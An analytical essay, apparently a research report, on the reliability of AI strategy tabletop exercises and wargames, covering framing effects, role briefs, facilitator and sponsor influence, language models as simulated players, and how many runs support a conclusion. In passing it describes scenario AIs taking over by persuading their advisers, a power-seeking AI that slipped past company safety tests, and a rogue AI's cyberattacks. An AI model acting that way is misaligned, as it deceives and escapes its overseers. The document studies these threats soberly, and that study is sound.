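If four parties to a treaty each cheat independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one breach is above 50% once *p* exceeds about 16%. Most treaties could therefore be breached even if each party kept its word five times out of six. With only two parties, each would have to cheat about 29% of the time for the same result. Adding two companies to a treaty between two governments can therefore make a breach more likely even if no one becomes less honest.

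The facilitators' recollections don't separate treaties that faced the check from any that didn't. Such a comparison might mislead anyway, since a facilitator may use an optional rule mainly when a treaty already looks shaky. A better test would replace the question, in a random half of the treaties, with a neutral request for each party to describe privately what it will do next, so that teams could still cheat but the facilitator wouldn't have suggested it.

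### Wall Street and the community

Wording can affect players even when the rules stay the same. *The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004) studied this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other chooses, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Half of the participants played it as the "Wall Street Game" and half as the "Community Game".

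In the first experiment, 48 male Stanford undergraduates played seven rounds. Their dormitory advisers had predicted how likely they were to cooperate. The second experiment, in Hebrew, involved Israeli pilots and their instructors. Participants cooperated more in the Community Game, both in the first round and overall, and the game's name had a far greater effect than the predictors had expected. Players' reputations didn't predict who would cooperate.

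The first experiment could have missed a moderate effect of character. If half of the 48 students had a reputation for cooperating and half for defecting, the two groups' first-round cooperation rates would have had to differ by about 28 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

The prediction error may be more useful to organisers, because the advisers knew the students and still underestimated how much a name would matter. An organiser who knows the players well could make the same mistake and blame them for a race that the opening slide helped cause.

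*Who cooperates in repeated games* cites several experiments, including the one by Liberman and colleagues, in which incidental details changed how people played cooperation games. But it also cites evidence that people who give more in the dictator game, where one person decides how much money to share with another, tend to give more to charity. They also tend to return money from a misaddressed envelope that reaches them months or years after the game. Behaviour in a game can therefore depend on wording and still reveal something about what people do outside it.

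AI exercises use similar labels. A facilitator who introduces "the AI race" suggests competition before anyone has considered the alternatives. Each player knows the others have heard the label too, so a player who would prefer to cooperate may race because they now expect their rival to. This could happen as easily in a group exercise as between two students.

The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI exercises. The students had two possible moves and fixed payoffs, while players in an AI exercise can propose a treaty, ask questions and argue for hours. That discussion might weaken the effect of the game's name, or strengthen it if the first person to speak repeats the name. Players also have role briefs, and someone told to maximise a company's profits may compete whatever the game is called.

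A facilitator could measure the effect of a scenario's name by calling the same scenario "the AI race" in some sessions and "the AI transition" in others. Players would write down their preferred first move before talking to anyone, and the session would then continue as usual. Comparing the written answers would show whether the name changed players' initial choices, and comparing the endings over many sessions would show whether that change lasted through the discussion.

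### A cautious Washington and a cautious Beijing

Role briefs can change much more about a role than its label. One player has described two runs of the AI Futures Project's exercise, each with one unusually cautious and competent government. In the first, the US executive was much more worried about AI than the player would expect of the real one, and led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. In the second, that government was China, which considered both American dominance and an existential catastrophe unacceptable. Humans won the first run easily by pausing, while AIs won the second just as easily.

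The player attributes much of the difference to bargaining power. The United States had more computing power and more international influence, and it could expect to win the race if negotiations failed, so China would accept almost any deal that left it a share of the future. China couldn't even persuade economic partners such as Brazil to support a counterproposal. In the second run, China was cautious but had nothing to offer the United States, which was ahead and unwilling to compromise.

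This explanation is plausible and, if true, important, because it suggests that the leader's caution matters more than the follower's. But much of the first ending was already written into the brief, which had the United States lead a pause. The exercise therefore tested whether others would go along with a pause, not whether an American government would attempt one.

The first run resembled *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project has since published. It describes "Plan A", in which decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and calls the plan a recommendation rather than a prediction. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that a scenario can't stress-test a policy while assuming the political change the policy needs. The same objection applies to a role-play that begins with a cautious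 and capable president.

According to Friedman, the plan's authors individually give it only a 3–15% chance of happening, and in their analysis they estimate about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. One run in which a pause worked easily is compatible with those estimates, but a player who saw only that run might become too confident in the plan.

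The two runs may also have had different players, and the AI probably had different goals. The person playing the AI draws its goals from a set that includes good, bad and mixed ones. In the second run, the AI sought a great deal of power within some ethical limits, and the American companies' safety tests missed this because they mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour. Nobody can say what would have happened if the cautious American government had faced the same AI, or if the cautious Chinese government had faced a more benevolent one.

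The facilitator's rulings may have mattered too. The player observed that AIs could effectively take over early by persuading the people they advised, but wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the exercises. Adler, who played the AI in another run, says his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's would be. Someone therefore has to decide how much more success to give the AI than its player's plans would justify. A facilitator who is generous to the AI could make almost any pause seem too late.

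The organisers' comments suggest that the players' choices may also have mattered. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, thought China could have played more aggressively, for example by pushing for a deal early on. The run began about nine months before superintelligence, which gave China little time to recover from a slow start. The project writes in its description of the standard exercise that governments are sometimes "asleep at the wheel" and cede power to the leading company. Governments' attentiveness therefore varies between runs even when the organisers haven't made a government unusually cautious.

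Chance alone could also have produced the opposite endings, so the contrast is weak evidence that the briefs caused them. It is still a good reason to run more games with these briefs.

### Senior players and sponsors

Facilitators don't always control their games. Downes-Martin (2014), in *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, describes interference by the game director's superiors, by senior players and by sponsors. He watched a retired three-star officer who was leading a team redesign a game during play, which seriously damaged the results. In another game, a superior and a sponsor's representative forced changes halfway through, so analysts couldn't compare play before and after them. These are one person's experiences of military games, so they show that interference happens but not how often.

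In an AI exercise, a former minister might dismiss inspections as unrealistic, and a younger facilitator might quietly stop offering them. The group would then race partly because its most senior player had removed the alternative. Downes-Martin advises directors to agree on the design with senior players beforehand, and to record who asked for any later change and how it probably affected the game. That record would also help when organisers edit a scenario between runs, as RAND did.

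Sponsors can influence a game before it starts. Downes-Martin warns that some want to promote an answer they have already chosen. A group that campaigns against an AI race may prefer a game that ends in disaster, while an AI company may prefer one in which a responsible company wins. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that 22 of their games were paid workshops. They don't report any client asking for a particular ending, and most of the pressure they acknowledge comes from their own role as designers and facilitators.

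A game can succeed for its sponsor and still be poor evidence. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) defines a healthy game as one that meets its objectives, and adds that even a healthy game can have harmful side effects. If the objective is to make executives take catastrophic risks seriously, a frightening game that ends in war may be healthy by that definition. Someone who later cites the war as a forecast may be using the game for a purpose its designers never intended.

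### A brief is an assumption

Designers can reply that real decision-makers also face incentives and framings. Investors reward companies for being first, politicians talk about beating China, and governments sometimes consider breaking treaties. A game with no competitive elements wouldn't be neutral, because it would build in the assumption that leaders don't care who is ahead. On this view, a brief that makes players race can be useful if real leaders face similar incentives.

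Designers have to defend the role brief separately from the game's results. If players race because the rules reward a lead, the game supports the claim that such rewards encourage racing, but it can't show that real leaders value a lead as much as the designers assumed. Organisers should therefore state the incentives they have assumed, and change them to see whether the result depends on them.

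The AI Futures Project's exercises suggest a simple set of variations.

| | China's government behaves as expected | China's government is unusually cautious and competent |
|---|---|---|
| **US government behaves as expected** | Most runs of the standard exercise end with superintelligence | AIs won the one run described |
| **US government is unusually cautious and competent** | Humans won the one run described | No run described |

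To compare the four combinations fairly, the organisers would need to run each one several times, with the same starting date and rulings, and assign players at random. They should also use the same mix of AI goals for each combination, so that friendly AIs aren't concentrated in one of them. The cautious brief should describe what the government fears and how capable it is, without telling the player to pursue a pause.

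If groups with a cautious US government usually agreed to a pause and the others usually didn't, that would support the claim that a pause is achievable when the leading country wants one badly enough. A second set of runs with less persuasive AIs would show whether that claim depends on the facilitator's assumption about how persuasive AIs are.

Organisers will still tend to vary only the assumptions they already doubt. They could have one of the briefs written by a critic, such as a China specialist who thinks Beijing would never accept inspections, or an executive who thinks companies would welcome an enforceable pause. If players reached the same decisions under the critic's brief, the result would be harder to dismiss as a reflection of the organisers' own views.

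## Whether repeated runs of one scenario converge

To tell whether a new brief has changed what players decide, an organiser must know how much decisions vary when the brief stays the same. Runs converge when groups reach similar outcomes or raise similar themes. For outcomes, one simple measure is the chance that two runs picked at random ended the same way. If three groups out of four recommend a deal with China and the fourth recommends a military build-up, three of the six possible pairs agree. The calculation is quick but requires a record of how every run ended.

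### Four groups and a rogue AI

RAND gave its rogue-AI scenario, Robot Insurgency, to four very different groups. Smith and colleagues ran it over two months starting in spring 2025, with 50 participants in all.

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals (the most senior officials) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
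| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

For many of the themes, Smith and colleagues also say how many runs raised them.

| Runs | What came up |
|---|---|
| All four | Who launched the attack; whether more attacks would follow; whether officials could shut down vulnerable machines; backups for critical infrastructure; ways to strike back at the rogue AI; cooperation with other countries, including China; using AI for cyberdefence |
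| Two | How the public would react; security and civil rights concerns about shutdown switches |
| One | Communications that the AI couldn't compromise; making the analysis of attacks part of a wider investment in cyberdefence |

Many themes appeared in all four runs, but a theme can appear in every run even if few players care about it. Suppose each participant independently has a 20% chance of raising some concern. There is then a 93% chance that it comes up in a group of 12 (1 − 0.8¹²), and about a 77% chance that it comes up in all four of RAND's groups. A policy that only a fifth of players favoured would rarely win a majority in even one group.

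The scenario also prompted some of these themes. In the first turn, the US government is already considering whether to shut down digital systems and whether to use military force against any state involved, so a two-hour discussion was very likely to mention shutdowns. It is more informative that players in every run questioned whether the government could carry out a shutdown on that scale, because the set-up did not require them to.

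Players came closest to agreeing on a policy in the second turn. Once they learned that a rogue AI was to blame, players in all four runs said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital, and that a back channel to Beijing would help. Much of the earlier disagreement over how to treat China may therefore have come from uncertainty about the facts.

It is encouraging that participants in all runs reportedly wanted cooperation, but that doesn't mean all four groups recommended it to the president. The result may not apply to a race, which one country can still hope to win, whereas a rogue AI threatens both countries at once. Players also worried that China or other states would take advantage of the crisis, and asked for ways to deter them.

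Some agreement may have come from players looking for options that avoided the argument. They discussed "no-regret" responses, which would make sense whoever had launched the attack, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of military communications. Two groups with opposite suspicions about China could both recommend these steps and appear to converge, even though they might have disagreed as soon as they had to choose between confronting China and asking for its help.

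The participant table can't show whether rank or experience mattered, because Smith and colleagues don't report results by group. They don't say whether the idea about secure communications came from the officials in the fourth run or the junior analysts in the third, or what each group recommended. A table listing each run's group make-up, main recommendation and any dissent would help answer this question more than several more runs reported the same way.

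Even that table would be hard to interpret, since the organisers edited both the scenario and the proposed courses of action as they learned from earlier runs. If the numbering follows the order of play, the group made up entirely of current and former officials also received the most heavily revised version. Either the players or the edits could explain any difference between that group and the first. Changes to the courses of action seem especially likely to matter, because players discuss those options. Clearer options could make groups look more alike by removing confusion, or less alike by forcing them to take sides.

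The format also limits how much runs can differ. Whatever a group recommends in the first turn, it faces the same rogue AI in the second. In a game like Intelligence Rising, by contrast, early decisions change later ones, so groups soon face different choices. Suppose a game has four decisions in a row, and 80% of groups take the usual option each time. Two groups will match on any one decision 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but on all four only 21% of the time (0.68⁴). An analyst would therefore find much more convergence by comparing single decisions than by comparing whole histories of the same games.

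### Three cabinets in Europe

A more recent series was run in different countries with players of fairly similar rank. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions with senior government policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

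In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. Their government had publicly backed and funded the company behind FlowGPT, an AI model that criminals were now using for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor openly released the weights of an equally capable model with few safety constraints, so anyone could download and run it. The government had some influence over the company it had funded, but none over people running the downloaded model.

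The same issues dominated all three sessions. Officials debated when a wave of attacks becomes a national crisis, whether to act against a company the state had championed, and how to judge a model's risks when the only assessment came from its developer. They also discussed open-weight misuse, the protection of infrastructure, how to use the crisis to build better institutions, and how widely to share intelligence. (The summary of the findings announces six issues and then lists seven, so the number of shared themes depends partly on how analysts divide them up.)

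As in Robot Insurgency, the scenario already contained several of these themes. Players given a story about a state-backed company will discuss such companies whether they meet in Berlin, The Hague or Paris. The debate about whether the attacks amounted to a crisis seems more revealing. Participants spent time working out what they were facing that they could have spent responding, and concluded that governments should agree on thresholds in advance.

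Participants who agreed on the issues still proposed different responses. Shamir and colleagues report suggestions for protecting infrastructure that ranged from limiting who could use the AI model to staging mock attacks on essential systems. For intelligence sharing, the options were small networks of trusted allies or broad sharing that might include potential adversaries. The summary combines the three sessions, so it does not show whether all three cabinets were divided in the same way or each united behind a different answer. Nationality would have made little difference to outcomes in the first case and a large difference in the second.

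The European priorities also resemble the American ones. Players in the two series, which together included seven groups from four countries, wanted governments to be able to analyse AI systems themselves, know which infrastructure was exposed, have plans for talking to the public and set up international channels before a crisis. But both series used RAND's Day After method, involved cyberattacks and aimed to identify preparations that governments should make, so the lists could easily be similar because the groups were asked similar questions about similar emergencies.

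The clearest difference is that the Americans spent much of their time on China, while the Europeans spent much of theirs on a company at home. The difference in their scenarios is enough to explain this. Swapping the scenarios between the two groups would show whether nationality also played a part.

### Longer series with human players

RAND has repeated other scenarios more often. In six runs of Two Moonshots, Predd, Chessen and Smith found that recommendations depended on players' judgements. Shenk and colleagues ran the Viral Uplift scenario ten times with 119 participants. It begins with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus that causes a pandemic. Ten runs would start to show how outcomes are distributed, if someone recorded a comparable decision at the end of each. Girven has named another scenario, Cyber Surprise, as the subject of a future report.

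Researchers outside AI strategy have run much larger studies. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame with 580 players to study how new technologies affect the risk of nuclear war. Schneider told The Record, a news site, that she generally puts players in groups of four to six and gives them roles such as head of state or finance minister. At that size, 580 players would make roughly 97 to 145 groups.

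Schneider and colleagues compared three predictions. Leaders who are unsure whether hackers could disable their weapons might strike early, before they lose the ability, or they might hold back because they don't know what would happen. The third prediction was that certainty is the greater danger, because a country confident in its technology might launch an aggressive campaign against its enemy's forces. Schneider and colleagues conclude that uncertainty and fear about cyber vulnerabilities created no immediate incentive to act pre-emptively.

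A result like that concerns the difference between conditions, and groups within each condition can still vary a lot. If 20% of groups struck first when they feared hackers and 20% did so when they didn't, the fear would have had no effect. Yet two groups facing the same situation would make different choices 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). Someone interested in how a crisis might end would want to know about that 20%, even though the hypothesis test measures only the difference between the two rates.

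*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes another large wargame, which gives some idea of how groups differ and is closer in subject to AI strategy. The 214 participants, who had academic, intelligence, military or government backgrounds, played in 48 teams. Each team advised the US president during a standoff near Taiwan in 2026 between an American carrier group and many small Chinese militia vessels. The teams recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second move, every team learned that the president had used the weapon anyway and that a misfire had caused Chinese casualties.

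Lamparth and colleagues randomly varied what they told teams about the scenario. Telling teams that China wanted to escalate the conflict, or to maintain the status quo, affected the teams as a whole, but information about the weapon's accuracy or its crew's training had no detectable effect.

Some teams also tended to be more aggressive than others. Of the teams that acted aggressively in the first move, 94% did so again in the second, while 65% of those that first tried to calm things down became aggressive. The story continued the same way whatever teams did in the first move, so the gap probably reflects lasting differences between them. The situation mattered too, since most of the initially restrained teams became aggressive after the misfire.

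These figures suggest that convergence depends on who is playing. Two teams that both began aggressively would make the same kind of choice in the second move about 89% of the time (0.94² + 0.06²), compared with about 55% (0.65² + 0.35²) for two teams that both began with restraint. The second figure is only slightly above the 50% expected if each team tossed a coin. An organiser who recruited hawkish teams might conclude that the crisis left players little choice. The percentages would change somewhat if "aggressive" were defined differently, because the researchers had to classify 21 possible actions and teams could choose several at once.

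### Language models as players

Recruiting 48 teams of experts takes a lot of work, but a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can play the same scenario hundreds of times. If its decisions resembled people's, organisers could use it to measure run-to-run variance with little effort.

Lamparth and colleagues tested this idea with three older models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They gave a single model the scenario and a description of six players, and had it write the team's discussion and then its decision. They simulated 80 games for each set-up. Broadly the same parts of the scenario affected the models and the experts. GPT-3.5's choices were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4's on ten and GPT-4o's on nine, so the newer models weren't closer to the experts on this measure.

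The simulated players were much less convincing as individuals. Changing their age, gender or profession made no significant difference to any action. Lamparth and colleagues then described every member of a team as a strict pacifist or, in other games, as an aggressive sociopath, and still found no significant difference. An organiser would expect two such teams of human players to play very differently. Members of the simulated teams also usually stated a preference, agreed with each other and moved on, even when instructed to argue.

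A team's starting attitude mattered less in most of the simulations than among human teams. In the second move, the gap between human teams that began aggressively and those that began with restraint was 29 percentage points. The gap was 26 points for GPT-4, 14 for GPT-4o and 13 for GPT-3.5. Every simulated GPT-4o team that began aggressively stayed aggressive.

Longer conversations also generally made the simulated teams more aggressive and led them to choose more actions. A researcher who sets the conversation's length therefore influences the outcome, much as a facilitator does, and may not notice.

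Work with newer models suggests that results depend on which model is playing. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) compares four of them in a game that can end in war. In the basic version, GPT-5 and Gemini were highly prone to conflict, GPT-5 Mini was in between and Sonnet was strongly cooperative. Running only Sonnet, however many times, would have given a very different picture of the game from running only GPT-5.

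Changes to the game nevertheless shifted the rate of war in the same direction for all four models. Adding more powers increased it by 5 percentage points for GPT-5, 10 for Gemini, 20 for GPT-5 Mini and 30 for Sonnet. The models that fought most to begin with had less room to increase, so these numbers don't show that Sonnet was the most sensitive. When the game had a fixed number of periods, war broke out in every run for every model.

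A fixed end can have this effect because, if everyone expects betrayal in the last period, promises lose their value in the period before, and so on back to the start. Models' training data includes many explanations of this argument. People who hadn't heard of it might keep cooperating for much longer, so the perfect agreement between models doesn't mean that human groups would agree. That agreement is still a good reason to test a hidden final turn in AI exercises, since players usually know when the session ends.

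The choice of player also seems to matter in simulated nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models chose from a ladder of actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which scored 1,000. They played 21 games across seven scenarios, and Payne compares three games of one scenario, a test of whether a country will stand by its allies.

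| Players | Highest escalation | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude against Gemini | 850 (threat of strategic nuclear attack) | 16 turns |
| GPT-5.2 against Claude | 575 (above the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons) | 19 turns |
| GPT-5.2 against itself | 125 (nuclear signalling only) | 40 turns |

Payne takes this as evidence that the character of the players can outweigh the structure of the situation. The contrast is striking, but he reports only one game per pairing, and chance played a large part in the simulation. Any nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of turning into a more extreme one by accident, and accidents occurred in 86% of games. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, it had chosen a less extreme action that an accident then escalated. Several more games between the same pairs would show how much of the contrast was due to chance.

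GPT-5.2's play also clearly depended on the scenario. In scenarios without a deadline, its typical peak was 175 and it lost all four games against the other models. With a deadline, its typical peak was 900 and it won six of eight games. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed, as he acknowledges. If he had run only the scenarios without deadlines, GPT-5.2 would have looked reliably restrained.

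The models converged completely on one point, as none of them chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering in over 300 turns. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions hard for them, or that they regarded any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules could also explain it. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and gaining enough territory won the game, so a model trying to win had little reason to concede. Changing only that rule would show whether the refusal came from the models or the scoring.

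### Why models can agree when people wouldn't

Running one model many times is a little like asking one person the same question many times. The answers can vary, because a model selects its words partly at random, but they vary around that model's own tendencies. A series of human runs also includes the differences between people. Statisticians separate the two:

total variance = average variance within players + variance between players' averages.

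Suppose half of all potential players would race 90% of the time, and the other half would race 10% of the time. If racing counts as 1 and restraint as 0, the variance within each player is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The two groups' averages, 0.9 and 0.1, are each 0.4 away from the overall average of 0.5, so the variance between players is 0.4² = 0.16, and the total is 0.25. If a model behaves exactly like someone in the first half, two of its runs would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), whereas two people chosen at random would agree only 50% of the time. Repeated runs of the model would therefore greatly understate how much people differ, even though it copies one person perfectly.

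Models may also settle on a typical answer and vary less than real people do. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) calls this the "average persona". It reviews 14 studies that compared simulated behaviour with human data. All 14 checked whether the averages matched, but only nine checked the variance, and most of those nine found less variance among models than among people. In an AI strategy exercise, human groups might split between an all-out race and a treaty while a model kept recommending the same cautious compromise.

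A model can correctly predict how a change affects people's choices and still misjudge how much those choices vary. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeated experiments on business decisions with language models in place of people. Most of the models reproduced many of the original findings about what influences people's choices. But in one experiment shown in detail, human answers were spread over a wide range while the models' answers clustered on a few values. The paper measures this gap as |σ_LLM − σ_human|, the absolute difference between the two standard deviations. A model could therefore help predict whether a closer rival makes racing more common but be of little use for predicting how often groups would break with the majority.

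*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) offers some positive evidence. It describes research in which ChatGPT-4 reproduced the spread of human behaviour in games of trust, fairness and cooperation, although some simulations were more cooperative and altruistic than people. It also describes findings that more capable models are more deterministic. If that holds for role-play, a more capable model would give a more definite answer about what a strong player might do, but an even worse estimate of how much real players vary.

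Researchers can easily make a model's answers more random, but the extra variation might not resemble the variation among human players. A human player's decisions are connected by underlying views, so a player who distrusts China refuses inspections and also favours a faster programme. Random noise would vary those two decisions independently. Using several different models as players produces more lasting differences, but these come from how a few companies trained their products, and there is no reason to expect them to match the differences between a general, an executive and a student.

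Assigning personalities to simulated players could help if the model acts on them, but the results with pacifists and sociopaths suggest researchers must check this each time. A team could take a scenario that people have already played, such as the Taiwan crisis with its 48 expert teams, and compare how often two human runs agree with how often two simulated runs do. If the simulated runs agreed much more often, their agreement on a new AI scenario would be little evidence of how people would play it.

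A model that fails this test can still be useful to an organiser who keeps editing a scenario, as RAND did. Before each new session, the organiser could have several models play the old and new versions many times. If adding a sentence about inspections made all the models more willing to sign a treaty, the organiser would have a reason to keep that sentence fixed across the human runs. If the sentence didn't change how the models played, human players might still react to it, so the organiser should record the edit anyway.

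## How many runs are achieved and what that number can show

There are far fewer runs with human players than simulated runs, and the largest totals combine different scenarios. Girven reports that by late 2025, RAND had run its AGI exercises 52 times, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. That averages just under six runs per scenario and, since each session lasts two hours, 13 to 14 players per run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page, which appears to be newer, gives the total as "hundreds of immersive simulations" but doesn't break it down, so one scenario could have had 20 runs or 100.

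*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. Its writers wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again, so the exercises may not all have had the same starting point. Very senior players may be available only once. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held a single exercise for *Red Kraken* with members of two committees of the US House of Representatives.

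| Exercise | Source | Runs | Players per run | Runs per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 43 | Usually 8–12, but 20–60 at conferences | 43 |
| Robot Insurgency | Smith and colleagues | 4 | 11–14 | 4 |
| Two Moonshots | Predd and colleagues | 6 | 10–16 in the standard format | 6 |
| Viral Uplift | Shenk and colleagues | 10 | About 12 (119 in total) | 10 |
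| All nine RAND scenarios to late 2025 | Girven | 52 | 13–14 | About 6 |
| European cyber misuse exercises | Shamir and colleagues | 3 | 15–20 | 3 |
| Exercises behind *AI 2027* | AI 2027 | About 25 | 8–14 recommended | 25 at most |
| Red Kraken | CSIS | 1 | One bipartisan group | 1 |

The RAND rows can't be added up, because the total of 52 already includes runs of individual scenarios such as Two Moonshots. For RAND's work on business and civil society, the counts range from the five exercises that Cibralic and colleagues draw on to the 26 games in RAND's report on economic and societal impacts. Those 26 games cover two scenarios, which would mean 13 runs of each if RAND divided them evenly.

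RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a similarly small series from the 1990s, which used the same "Day After" method to study attacks on information systems. RAND ran the exercise six times, in evolving versions, which is as many runs as Two Moonshots had.

### What keeps the numbers low

Players' time is probably the tightest limit on the number of runs. RAND needs at least ten people with varied professional backgrounds, and Smith and colleagues scheduled sessions only for dates when they were confident of getting such a group. If ten officials each have a 90% chance of keeping the appointment, all ten turn up only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so the organiser has to invite spares, who are just as busy. Of the 50 players in the four Robot Insurgency runs, 17 were current or former officials.

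Facilitators are also scarce. Three people ran all 43 games of Intelligence Rising over almost four years, about one game a month, and each game took four to five hours. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say the team has been growing since 2023, but a new facilitator has to know enough about AI research, business strategy and relations between great powers to rule on unexpected moves immediately. RAND's format requires fewer rulings, but each session still needs an expert to brief the players and someone to take notes.

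More elaborate games take more time and staff. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, a full-scale wargame can last more than a week, take a year or longer to plan, and need many facilitators, note-takers and adjudicators. A ten-person game of Intelligence Rising takes about 46 player hours, compared with 27 for an average RAND run, so ten such games use as much of players' time as about 17 RAND runs. But Intelligence Rising can show whether a treaty survives several turns, which a two-hour discussion can't.

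An exercise needs fewer people if an AI system plays the opponent. In Red Kraken, CSIS needed people for only one side because a custom agent, trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, played Beijing. If other organisers reused such an agent, their runs would be easier to compare, but every run would share the agent's mistakes about China.

Scenarios also go out of date. RAND usually sets its exercises 12 to 18 months ahead and asks players to assume that technology and geopolitics will otherwise be much as they are today, so the same script describes a different world each time AI advances. Robot Insurgency is set in late 2025 and early 2026, so anyone running it later would have to change the date and perhaps the AI's capabilities. Updates can also split a series of games. In 2023, the designers of Intelligence Rising added a "policy tree" to reflect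 new research on governing AI, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded the games that used it from their set of 43.

### When every run ends the same way

The number of runs needed depends on the claim. If runs are independent and each has a 50% probability of ending with a recommendation to cooperate with China, four runs will all end that way about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Four unanimous runs therefore narrowly fail to rule out a 50% probability at the usual 5% standard.

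The lowest rate that is still reasonably compatible with *n* unanimous runs is the one that would produce such agreement just 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit:

*p*ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Runs, all with the same result | Lower limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 6 | 61% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 24 | 88% |

The 61% is a lower limit on the share of groups that would cooperate, not an estimate of that share. The true rate could be close to 100%, but six runs are too few to rule out that nearly four groups in ten would do something else. A single exception lowers the limit considerably. If nine runs out of ten agree, the limit is about 61%, the same as for six unanimous runs. To claim that at least 95% of groups would cooperate, an organiser would need 59 runs without an exception.

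The same method applies to things that never happen. No team in Intelligence Rising delayed releasing a radically transformative system because of imminent safety concerns. If all 43 games gave a team that choice, the upper limit on the share of games with a delay is

1 − 0.05^(1/43) ≈ 7%.

Some games may never have reached the choice, so 43 is the maximum. If only 30 did, the limit would be about 10%, and if 20 did, 14%. This is still a much stronger result than four or six groups agreeing, provided the facilitators' memories are accurate.

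These limits also assume that the analyst chose the outcome before seeing the results. Suppose an analyst checks the notes of four runs for 20 independent yes-or-no features, such as whether the group wanted to inform the public, and each feature is equally likely to be present or absent. The chance that all four runs match on a particular feature is 2 × 0.5⁴, or one in eight. The chance that they match on at least one of the 20 is 1 − (7/8)²⁰, or about 93%, so an analyst who reports whichever feature matched will almost always find some agreement by chance. With ten runs, the chance of at least one match falls to about 4%.

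### Why 119 players are not 119 observations

Counting players instead of runs makes a series sound larger. The ten Viral Uplift runs had 119 players, but players in the same run influence each other, so even if each gave a separate recommendation at the end, their answers would provide less evidence than 119 independent ones.

How many fewer depends on the within-run correlation, *r*. It is 0 if players in the same run are no more alike than players in different runs, and 1 if everyone in a run always gives the same answer. With *m* players per run, the number of players has to be divided by the design effect:

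design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

Viral Uplift had an average of 11.9 players per run. If *r* were 0.3, the design effect would be 1 + 10.9 × 0.3 = 4.27, and the 119 players would carry as much information as 119 ÷ 4.27, or about 28, independent people. The value of 0.3 is only an illustration. An *r* of 0.1 would give 57 people, and an *r* of 0.6 would give 16.

Adding players to each run therefore helps very little. If Viral Uplift had put 24 players in each of its ten runs, the effective number at an *r* of 0.3 would have risen from 28 to only about 30. Spreading the same 240 players over 20 runs of the original size would have raised it to 56.

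Organisers can estimate *r* by recording each player's recommendation separately, and they could do this both before and after the discussion. A correlation that was low before and high afterwards would suggest that players were persuading each other or giving way. A high correlation before the discussion would mean that the organisers had filled each session with similar people.

### When the runs depend on each other

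The same correction applies to runs that share a facilitator. If a facilitator who thinks treaties rarely last runs 15 games, the failed treaties in all 15 partly reflect that one person's opinion. The three Intelligence Rising facilitators ran an average of about 14 games each, counting each game once. If the correlation between games with the same facilitator were just 0.1, the design effect would be 1 + 13.3 × 0.1 = 2.33, and the 43 games would provide about as much information as 18 independent games. As a rough guide, the upper limit on delays would then rise from 7% to about 15%.

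That calculation still assumes the facilitators were independent, although they regularly shared what they had learned. If all three ruled on safety similarly, that would affect every game, and comparing their games wouldn't reveal it.

Overlapping networks of players also make it more likely that someone knows the plot in advance. Someone who plays Robot Insurgency again will already know that a rogue AI is behind the attack, and may tell a colleague who hasn't played yet. Organisers can largely prevent this by keeping a list of past players and asking everyone not to discuss the plot.

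RAND and Intelligence Rising both recruited players by recommendation, which is harder to correct. More runs with players from the same network would only give a more precise estimate of that network's rate of cooperation, which could be far from the rate among the officials who would handle a real crisis.

Edits between runs, such as those RAND made to Robot Insurgency, also weaken the calculation because there may be no single true rate to estimate. For example, an improved description of the options could raise the chance of cooperation from 40% to 70% halfway through the series.

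### How many runs it takes to detect a change

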